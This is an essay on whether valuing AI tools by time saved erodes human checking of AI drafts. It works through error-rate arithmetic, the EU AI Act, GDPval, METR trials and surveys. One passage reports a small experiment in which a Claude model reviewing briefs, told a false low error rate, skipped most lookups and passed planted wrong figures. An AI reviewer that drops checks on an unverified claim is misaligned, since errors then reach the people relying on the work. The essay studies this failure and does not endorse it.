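# When time saved becomes the measure of AI usefulness, does human verification erode?

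## AI drafts, human checks, and what erosion would mean

AI systems now write the first draft of a good deal of professional work, from the note a doctor files after a visit to the label that determines whether a post stays online. A person then checks, or verifies, the draft by comparing it with the source, the facts or the requirements. They correct it where necessary and sign or approve it.

Employers and vendors often report the value of such tools as time saved, meaning how much less time workers spend than they would doing the same work without the tool. Checking reduces the time saved, so a tool looks better when reviewers check less, at least until someone finds the errors they missed. People worry that checking will erode as a result, but they use "erode" for several different changes that do not always occur together.

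### The same workflow in four workplaces

An ambient AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it into the patient's record.

In software, an AI coding agent writes a change and submits it for review as a pull request (Meta calls it a diff). Before the change joins the main code, a programmer reads the changed lines, looks at the test results, and approves the change or sends it back.

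In translation, a machine translates the whole text and the translator corrects it, which is called post-editing. The translator compares the machine's version with the original and delivers the corrected text to the client.

In content moderation, a model assigns a post a label, such as harassment or spam, before a moderator sees it. The moderator compares the post with the platform's rules and confirms or overturns the label.

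These jobs differ in what the reviewer can compare the draft with. A translator has the original on the screen, while a clinician may have only the memory of a conversation that ended an hour ago. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither the reviewer nor the agent can inspect the whole of a large codebase, so the evidence a reviewer needs is missing unless the surrounding software records it. Five minutes of checking therefore provides quite different amounts of assurance in different jobs.

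### Checking as a condition of deployment

In all four workplaces, the case for using the tool depends on a person checking its output at the end. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer and calls them the "final filter". It adds that this arrangement relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

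European law turns the same premise into a requirement. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 requires the companies that provide them to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Under point 4(b), they must also be able to keep in mind that people can slip into "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, though police, border and asylum work may be exempt.

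Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary of the amending law by the law firm Lewis Silkin. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

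Even then, much of the work described above will probably fall outside the article. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list eight areas in which stand-alone systems can count as high-risk, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Clinical notes, code review, translation and content moderation are not on the list in their own right. Medical devices can qualify by another route, for which the European Commission sets two conditions: the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. An ambient AI scribe that fails either condition stays outside the high-risk category.

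According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, software that only transcribes court hearings is not high-risk, but that could change if an AI system then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. Medical scribes take a similar step when they condense a conversation into a note, though the court example does not establish how they would be classified.

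Under the draft guidelines, a provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a human reviewer, because the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A different part of the Act does reward review. Gibson (2026) reports in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect* that, since 2 August 2026, companies that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose its origin unless the text has had substantive human review. Firms that want to avoid this disclosure now have a reason to say that someone checked the text.

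The law sets no standard for how well the checking must work. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must find or how to measure it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, and that it divides responsibility for mitigating the bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations will have duties on competence and training under Article 26(2), which Lewis Silkin notes survived the amendment. But a hospital could train every doctor and display a warning on every screen, and still not know how many errors its doctors catch.

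### Over-trust, complacency and bias

The legal phrase "relying or over-relying" covers several distinct failings. Suppose an AI scribe writes "left knee" when the patient complained about the right.

Over-trust is a mistaken belief about how reliable the drafts are. For example, the doctor thinks one note in a hundred contains such an error when the true figure is one in twenty. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system because it is usually right. A complacent doctor may know the true figure and still skim after a month of clean notes. Automation bias is accepting the machine's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when the doctor remembers the patient pointing to the right knee, reads "left" in the draft, and signs it.

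The remedies differ too. Publishing the true error rate might correct over-trust but would do little for a doctor whose attention drifts. AHRQ defines automation bias more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on automation, and associates it with time pressure and high workload. It also notes the irony that hospitals often bring in AI tools to reduce the burden on clinicians, who may have to review less carefully to get that benefit.

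Less checking does not prove any of these failings, because a reviewer who correctly believes the drafts have improved may reasonably spend less time on each one.

### Effort, detection and escapes

Erosion can mean that reviewers spend less effort on each draft, that they find a smaller share of the errors, or that more errors remain when the work is handed over.

The draft error rate, q, is the share of drafts that contain an error that matters. The detection rate, s, is the share of those errors the reviewer finds. An error the reviewer misses is an escaped error, and the escape rate is q × (1 − s).

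Suppose an early tool has a q of 20%, with at most one error per draft, and reviewers catch 95% of the errors (s = 95%). In 1,000 drafts with 200 errors, reviewers catch 190 and miss 10. A better tool then lowers q to 2%, and s falls to 60%. The same number of drafts now contains 20 errors, of which reviewers catch 12 and miss 8. The escape rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8%, so the finished work is slightly better even though reviewers have become much worse at detecting errors.

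| Per 1,000 drafts | Errors present | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tool, s = 95% | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Better tool, s = 95% | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Better tool, s = 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Better tool, s = 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |

With q at 2%, the break-even detection rate is 50%. Below that, more errors escape than under the early tool. If the better tool also doubles output to 2,000 drafts, 16 errors escape at 60% detection, compared with 10 under the early tool, although each document is safer than before.

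The detection rate s still matters after escapes have fallen, because a low s is dangerous when q jumps, for instance after a faulty software update. If q went back to 20% for a week while reviewers still caught only 60% of errors, 80 errors would escape in every 1,000 drafts, compared with 10 at the reviewers' old detection rate.

Detection can also fall without any change in the reviewers. Suppose that 180 of the early tool's 200 errors were obvious and 20 were subtle, and that reviewers caught 178 of the obvious ones and 12 of the subtle ones, for a total of 190, or 95%. The better tool makes only the 20 subtle errors. The same reviewers, working with the same care, still catch 12 of them, so their detection rate falls to 60%. These are the figures in the table. Anyone who blames a fall in s on the reviewers first has to rule out this kind of change in the mix of errors.

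Effort is an even less reliable guide to whether checking has eroded. A clinician might read a note in half the time and catch just as many errors if the software now links each sentence to the supporting passage in the recording. A translator might spend as long as ever on each page but catch fewer of the mistakes, because those left in the draft read so smoothly.

### Why the usual records are ambiguous

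Few organisations know q or s. They use logs of minutes, edits or comments to infer review depth, meaning how thoroughly someone checked a draft. Each of these measures can be interpreted as harmless or worrying.

A draft may go unedited because it was correct or because nobody read it. As tools improve, the share of unedited drafts would be expected to rise whether reviewers check perfectly or not at all. The log would record only the "caught" column of the table. If detection held steady at 95%, corrections would fall from 190 to 19. If it slid to 60%, they would fall to 12. The manager would see corrections drop by at least 90% in both cases, and the only sign of weaker checking would be a difference of seven corrections per thousand drafts.

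Twelve corrections are also consistent with different numbers of missed errors. If q is 2% and the checker detects 60% of errors, 8 escape. If q is about 1.3% and the checker detects 95%, fewer than one does. The log records q × s, but errors reach the patient or customer at a rate of q × (1 − s), and nobody can calculate the second from the first without knowing q or s separately.

In real logs, many edits have nothing to do with errors. A doctor who rewrites every note in a favourite style makes many changes but may still miss that a note names the wrong knee. Counting comments on a pull request has the same weakness, because ten remarks about variable names count for more than one about a security hole.

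Time is no better as a measure of checking. A pull request that takes a long time to approve may have sat untouched until somebody was free. Jarmak notes that review capacity in large organisations was scarce even before agents began producing code changes. As agents submit more changes, the wait could lengthen while reviewers spend less time reading, and the rising hours to approval would then look like growing diligence. Minutes with the document open measure checking more closely, but they include time spent on phone calls, and an expert who knows where to look may need only a short reading.

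### What would settle a case

The direct test of human checking is to give reviewers drafts with known errors during their ordinary work and count how many errors they catch. Laboratory experiments on missed errors work this way. In a live workplace, someone can plant the errors, provided that someone also removes any that reviewers miss before they do harm. Alternatively, experts can recheck a sample of approved drafts against the source. The errors they find, plus those the reviewers had already corrected, give an estimate of the total. Because experts miss some errors too, this estimate will usually be too low, which makes the reviewers' catch rate look higher than it is.

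Sample size is the practical obstacle. Jarmak's chapter on testing automated graders gives an example that applies just as well to people. Of 1,000 items, 950 are routine, 30 borderline and 20 defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so a single miss moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 items of each kind, one miss moves the rate by only 2.5 points, but the evaluator must reweight the results to reflect the real mix of work. As drafts improve, an organisation must examine more of them to estimate the detection rate from natural errors alone.

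To show that detection has fallen over time, researchers must test reviewers on errors that are equally hard to find at both dates. Otherwise, when a better tool leaves behind subtler errors, reviewers who miss them will look careless. Researchers also need to examine the screen that low-scoring reviewers worked from because, as Jarmak warns, a reviewer can appear ineffective when the interface hid the evidence. To blame the time-saved measure in particular, they would have to give the same drafts to reviewers with and without a time target and compare how many errors each group finds.

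## How time saved is measured, and whether checking is counted

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a thought experiment to ask which of two analysts saved more time. Both must write the same one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. Writing it by hand takes 90 minutes, but an AI model drafts it for both of them. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

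A manager who measured only time would credit the first analyst with saving 56 minutes and the second with saving 84. But the second analyst's brief goes out with two wrong figures. The extra 28 minutes are a gain only if the people who later find those figures can deal with them in less than 28 minutes, and by then the brief may have reached a client. Lijo, an independent researcher, argues that anyone measuring time saved should compare complete workflows with and without the tool, and count the errors in the finished work as well as the minutes.

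### Pricing an error in minutes

Lijo times each task from when a worker receives it until they hand over the result, then calculates time saved by subtracting the average time with the tool from the average without it.

Excess escaped errors are the share of finished pieces that contain an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they work without it. An independent auditor has to check both sets without knowing which is which. The subtraction is needed because people also make mistakes without the tool. If 2% of briefs written without AI contain an error and 5% of AI-assisted ones do, the excess is three percentage points. The excess can also be negative, when the tool catches mistakes that people would have made alone.

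A tool that saves time and lets through no extra errors is an easy choice. When it saves time but lets more errors through, someone has to weigh one against the other. Lijo does this with a break-even cost:

**Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task**

If a tool saves workers 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, somebody else has to sort out those errors. Over a hundred tasks the workers save 1,800 minutes, so the tool saves time overall if each extra error takes less than ten hours on average (1,800 ÷ 3 = 600 minutes). Correcting a wrong colour on a slide takes far less time than that, but a wrong figure in a contract could take much longer.

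Lijo leaves the reader, who knows the stakes, to supply the actual cost of an error. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to compare the extra cost of a treatment with the extra health it provides. The ratio also applies to a tool that makes people slower but more accurate, which is worth using only when an error costs more than the break-even figure.

### GDPval: from 100 times faster to 1.12

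On OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, the time saved depends heavily on whether checking is counted. The benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. According to Lijo, OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts".

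The benchmark paper *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert needs 404 minutes on average for one of the 220 tasks analysed. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster. This ratio doesn't include any time for a person to read the model's work. By the same method, the much weaker GPT-4o is 327 times faster than an expert, although graders preferred its work to the human's only 12.5% of the time.

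Patwardhan and colleagues then add the missing steps. In their simplest workflow, an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. Review takes 109 minutes on average. GPT-5 beat the human professional 39% of the time, so the expert has to redo the other 61%:

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

The one-try workflow makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, this rises to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, the one-try workflow is slower than working unaided, at 0.87 times the speed.

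Even a perfect model would not make this workflow anywhere near 100 times faster. If every GPT-5 draft were acceptable, the expert would still spend 4.5 minutes waiting for each one and 109 minutes reviewing it, so the speedup could not exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6 times. Lijo gives 1.12 to 3.56 as the full range for GPT-5. The lower figure assumes that every losing draft has to be redone from scratch, which is probably too harsh, because other experts who rated the losing drafts most often called them "acceptable but subpar".

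The review time is also uncertain. The 109 minutes come from graders who compared two or more pieces of work on a task they had not seen before. A reviewer who had set the task and had only one draft to read might be quicker. But finding every wrong figure in a report is a different job from picking the better of two reports, and might take longer. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, which other professionals then checked.

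GPT-5 is an older model, and newer ones would presumably win more often. The table below uses the same formula and GPT-5's drafting time, but varies the share of drafts the expert can accept. The last column assumes the expert spends half as long on review.

| Drafts accepted | Speed-up with 109-minute review | Review as a share of time spent | Speed-up with review cut in half |
|---|---|---|---|
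| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12× | 30% | 1.32× |
| 80% | 2.08× | 56% | 2.89× |
| 90% | 2.63× | 71% | 4.06× |
| 100% | 3.56× | 96% | 6.85× |

As drafts improve, review takes up most of the remaining time, and cutting review becomes the easiest way to increase the measured time saved. When 80% of drafts are accepted, an expert who halves review time saves more than one who switches to a model with 90% of drafts accepted.

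The formula doesn't penalize that shortcut, because it counts the reviewer's verdict as correct however long the review took. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic. The paper also leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work. Including it would make the tool look somewhat better, since a supervisor often reads a human draft too.

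### What the consultants' mistakes cost

GDPval has no figures for errors that survive review, but an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues does. They deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo uses their published results to calculate the break-even cost.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
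|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | about 49 min |
| GPT-4 plus an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min | about 47 min |

The consultants who received the overview saved 11.5 minutes each, but their answers were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The tool therefore saved time overall only if catching and undoing each additional wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time (11.5 divided by 0.245).

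That is slightly longer than doing the whole task by hand. If a colleague spotted each wrong answer at once and redid the work, AI would have saved a little time. But the colleague would have to check every answer to find the wrong ones, and the saving is too small to cover much checking. If a client acted on the advice first, 48 minutes would not be nearly enough to deal with the mistake.

It isn't clear why the consultants let so many errors through. They may have over-trusted GPT-4, or they may have reasoned that a mistake in an experiment would do little harm and wasn't worth much effort to find. Lijo notes that the published data cannot separate the two explanations. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well answer the same question correctly.

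Faster work isn't always less accurate. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants in the same experiment were 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher. Lijo also cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 reasoned better but took about two minutes longer per case, so the tool would have failed if judged only on time saved.

### METR's timed trials of programmers

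METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known study timing real work with and without AI. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues in their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) recounts that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, the issues took 19% longer with AI.

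The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools, so it is a historical result. The method still matters because the measured time included checking. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to developers spending more time reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code than they saved by not writing it.

For 230 of the issues in METR's data, the developers recorded how long they spent fixing their code after another programmer had reviewed it. Lijo finds that these fixes took an average of 14.9 minutes for issues with AI and 9.7 minutes for those without. The difference could be due to chance, and the times cover only problems that the reviewer noticed.

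Lijo also shows that the headline result depends on which average is used. Suppose a tool lengthens a 20-minute job to 40 minutes but cuts a 400-minute job to 300. Total time falls by 19%, but the average of the two percentage changes is a 37.5% increase. METR's 19% slowdown was a proportional average of this general kind. Measured by total hours, the same data give a slowdown of 24%. The result is also uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. Under a method designed for small samples, Lijo's range for the 19% figure just includes zero.

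The data also don't show how often AI helped. Each developer did each issue only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that issues took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks for that reason. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

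Two other measurement problems involve checking. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken them. When an agent writes the code, much of the human's time goes into giving instructions and reviewing the result, often in fragments that are hard to add up. Some developers also told METR that the finished work differed in quality with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. The time measurements did not account for these differences.

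### Logs and chat transcripts

Randomised trials are expensive, so most estimates come from cheaper records. Each of them leaves out part of the checking or the repair.

| Record | Does it count checking? | Does it count later repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed trial | Yes, if the clock runs until hand-over | Only if researchers follow the work afterwards |
| Software log | Only checking done in that software | Only if someone links the repair to the original draft |
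| Chat transcript | Only what the user types into the chat | Only if the user returns to the same chat |
| Self-report | If the respondent remembers to deduct it | Rarely, because someone else may do the repair |

Logs at least don't depend on memory. Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per patient visit for its AI scribe, but the scribe studies that Lobentanzer reviews measured savings of less than a minute per note. The time logged in a note includes reading and correcting the draft on that screen, so a clinician who signs without reading shows the largest saving.

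Other logs count output instead of time. CircleCI, a company that hosts automated build-and-test runs, analyzed 28 million of them, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main version of its code fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A manager who looked only at total activity would have seen a large gain, even though much of the extra code was not reaching the main version. These logs record automated checks, but not how carefully anyone read the code.

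An analyst can also estimate time saved from chat transcripts, of which AI companies hold millions. The analyst has to guess how long the task would have taken without AI, then subtract the length of the conversation. The analyst cannot see what the user did next, such as comparing the answer with a paper or running the code and finding that it failed.

Some checking does show up in the chat. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise, which suggests that they put their effort where mistakes were more likely or harder to spot. They may have checked the answers to the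 other two-thirds elsewhere, seen at a glance that they were right, or not checked them at all. The number of follow-ups also can't be converted into minutes.

### Asking people how much time they save

Surveys are the most common source of data on time saved. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest increase in value of any group.

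METR suggests a reason for the gap between speed and value: AI makes some low-priority jobs so quick that people start doing them. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken three days by hand, then report nearly three days saved. But without AI nobody would have built the chart, so AI added an hour of work. Someone should still check the chart as well.

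The same problem affects AI companies' estimates of their own productivity. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% productivity boost. They also said that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Some of that work was probably worth doing, but it can't be counted as time saved because the engineers would not have spent time on it without AI. METR points out that other company figures come from small samples. The surveys in the published safety reports for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Claude Mythos was a Slack poll of 130. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with AI, which would raise their estimates.

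Wider surveys of workers find smaller and very uneven savings. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that working time fell by 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous week, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of them saved almost nothing, and a few reported that their work took longer. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults, found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The national total therefore depends heavily on whether those workers checked the AI's output and, if they did, whether they subtracted the time it took.

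*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed scientists about both the time AI saved them and the time they spent checking its output. It reports that they saved an average of nearly seven hours a week and put most of that time back into research. The survey covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites the study's finding that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the savings checking AI output.

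A quarter of seven saved hours is an hour and 45 minutes. Whether to subtract this checking time depends on how the scientists understood the question. THE Journal describes the seven hours as net savings, which would mean the scientists had already deducted their checking. If they hadn't, a scientist who spent a quarter of the seven hours checking saved five and a quarter hours. The survey recorded how long they spent checking but not how many errors they found.

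Even an honest and careful respondent can report only on their own time. If an employee saves half an hour by sending out an unchecked report, and three colleagues each spend ten minutes working out what is wrong with it, the company has saved no time, but the employee would still report saving half an hour. Few surveys include a question about the time colleagues lose. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes a staff survey, answered by 412 employees, in which a company asked whether they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and how much time they had lost to it.

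## How much checking pays as drafts get better

Even a company that counted every minute, including those employees take from their colleagues, wouldn't want its reviewers to check as thoroughly as possible. When most drafts are correct, most of the time spent checking turns up nothing. Lijo's formula for how long a reviewer should look provides the strongest argument that people should check less as AI improves.

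### Choosing how long to look

In Lijo's model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, and does so with probability q. The reviewer decides in advance to spend V minutes checking it. If there is an error, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes of looking on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

**s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)**

If κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes, 63% of the remaining errors in the next five, and so on. Lijo borrows this curve from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

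An error the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. An escaped error costs somebody c minutes later on, and c is larger than R. The average cost of a draft, leaving aside the time it takes to request it, is the checking time plus the repairs plus the damage:

**V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c**

To find the cheapest V, consider what one more minute of checking would achieve. After V minutes, a share q × exp(−V/κ) of drafts still contain an undetected error. Another minute finds roughly 1/κ of those errors, and each one found saves c − R minutes. The extra minute pays for itself as long as

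**q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ > 1**

The reviewer should therefore stop once the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to

**q† = κ / (c − R)**

Solving for V gives the best checking time, V* = κ ln(q/q†). If q starts below q†, even the first minute of checking saves less time than it takes, and the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it goes unnoticed. The threshold q† is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

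| Draft error rate (q) | Best checking time | Detection rate (s) | Escape rate | Average total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85% | 22.8 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |

When q falls from 20% to 2%, the reviewer spends almost three quarters less time checking and misses a much larger share of the errors, but no more errors remain in the finished work. At 0.5%, the reviewer catches no errors, yet the finished work has fewer than it did after fifteen minutes of checking at a higher q.

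Detection falls about as far as in the earlier hypothetical case, but here the reviewer has made no mistake. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, most definitions of it require monitoring to fall below some normative rate. Here that rate is 4.3 minutes for a draft with a 2% chance of error, so a reviewer who spends that long isn't complacent, even if they used to take longer.

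The formula also implies that, until q drops below the threshold, a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate. Each tenfold fall in q removes about 11.5 minutes of checking without changing the escape rate. Higher stakes do reduce escapes. If an escaped error led to a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, q† would be about 0.08%, and a 2% error rate would justify about 16 minutes of checking, as much as a 20% error rate justifies when the loss is 600 minutes.

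Other models support the basic argument. In *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), the reviewer glances at each draft and estimates its risk. The best policy is to pass drafts below a certain risk without review and to spend time on the rest in proportion to the logarithm of their risk relative to that threshold. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among projects. As the AI improves, a worker who knows how good it is spends less time on each project, takes on more projects and successfully completes more.

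People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit in roughly this way. Users quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people working with AI agents, adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. After the AI had succeeded repeatedly, they saw less value in checking further. Jarmak cites experiments in which participants checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. But people can adjust in the right direction and still misjudge how much to check. One user in the interview study described checking a few functions in an agent's code and carrying on without reading the rest.

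### What over-trust does to the clock

Suppose that q is 20% but the reviewer believes it is 2%. They check for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8 and, because they find fewer errors, also spend slightly less time on repairs. Measured time falls by 12.3 minutes per draft.

The escape rate rises tenfold, from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds 7.6 errors per hundred drafts. At 600 minutes per error, that is 45.8 minutes lost per draft. Subtracting the 12.3 minutes saved leaves a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo's formula for this loss when both reviewers do at least some checking is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the error rate.

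Over a hundred drafts, the over-trusting reviewer saves about 20 hours, but other people lose about 76. Timing that stops at hand-over counts only the 20 hours, so this reviewer looks faster than a colleague who estimated the error rate correctly, just as the careless analyst looked faster than the careful one.

Trusting drafts too little does less harm than trusting them too much, but it looks worse when only time is measured, because it slows reviewers down while too much trust speeds them up. A reviewer who believes q is 20% when it is really 2% spends 11.6 minutes longer on each draft than they should. The extra checking prevents some errors, which reduces the net loss to about seven minutes.

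Over-trust of a given size becomes less harmful as drafts improve. If the true rate is 2% and the reviewer believes it is 0.2%, they stop checking and lose a net of only 2.5 minutes per draft. At a true rate of 0.5% they lose nothing, because not checking was already the right decision.

This is reassuring only if people's beliefs about the AI don't become more wrong as it gets better. In Qi and Wang's model, people misjudge how quickly the AI improves, so their error grows relative to the true failure rate. A worker who thinks it improves twice as fast as it does would believe a 20% failure rate was 4%, which is wrong by a factor of five, and a 2% failure rate was 0.04%, which is wrong by a factor of fifty. Qi and Wang show that if over-trust is severe enough, a better AI can reduce the number of successful projects, even below what the worker would have managed alone.

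Suppose each project takes an hour to set up and an hour of human work has a 63% chance of success. Under their formula, a person working alone would complete about 0.32 successful projects per hour. A worker who believes an AI succeeds half the time, when it actually succeeds 13% of the time, does no review and completes only 0.13 per hour. The threshold for giving up review is so low because the formula assumes a failed project earns nothing and does no further damage, and most employers would want more checking than that.

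### Proving that checking can stop

A company can safely stop checking only if it knows that q is below q†, and it has to check drafts to find that out. In Lijo's main example, it would have to fully audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

The number comes from calculating how likely a clean record is to occur by luck. If the true error rate were 0.85%, the chance that k drafts in a row were all clean would be (1 − 0.0085)^k. With 100 drafts, that chance is still more than 40%. It doesn't fall below 5% until k reaches 352, when the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold. The number of clean drafts needed is approximately 3 ÷ q†. If an escaped error lost the company 6,000 minutes, it would need about 3,600.

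An approved draft counts towards the total only if someone checked it properly and it involved the same kind of task as the others. A team that produced ten such drafts a week would need about eight months to audit 352, and by then the vendor might well have replaced the model. A run of clean drafts from the old model wouldn't prove much about the new one.

### A reviewer given the wrong error rate

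Lijo tested some of these predictions in 540 sessions in which one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed AI drafts. Each draft was a brief like the two analysts', with nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in a chosen share of the drafts. The filings were newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer had to look up the figures to check them.

The instructions set the time for each lookup at three minutes and the loss from each missed error at 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600).

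When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually, as the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate it looked up nothing in about three quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it looked up every figure in all of them. The predicted constant escape rate didn't appear either. No errors escaped at 10% and above, because nine lookups were enough to check every figure. The brief is an easy case, since nobody can check a long contract or a large code change so completely.

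Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than it did on the same 40 drafts with the correct rate, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. Twelve of the drafts contained a wrong figure, and the reviewer missed nine of them, so errors got through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the correct rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of damage.

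The model failed to correct the wrong figure only in reviews where it didn't look up a line that exposed it. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment gives no direct evidence about people. The reviewer was told its costs in its instructions and mostly did the arithmetic, which is not how a doctor reads a note at the end of a shift. The study was also small, and its errors were planted. Claude Haiku 5.5, which normally wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. At a threshold of 4.5%, about 67 clean audits would justify dropping the review, although Lijo cautions that the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings and weren't really independent.

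### When nobody knows the error rate

The case for checking less depends on the reviewer knowing q, which they may not learn from experience. Qi and Wang point out that an AI's performance varies between tasks and that new versions often arrive within months. People also usually see whether an AI was right only when they followed its advice. Someone reviewing drafts has a similar problem if the errors they miss surface much later, in another department. A reviewer who checks less will find fewer errors, and could easily take that as evidence that the drafts have improved.

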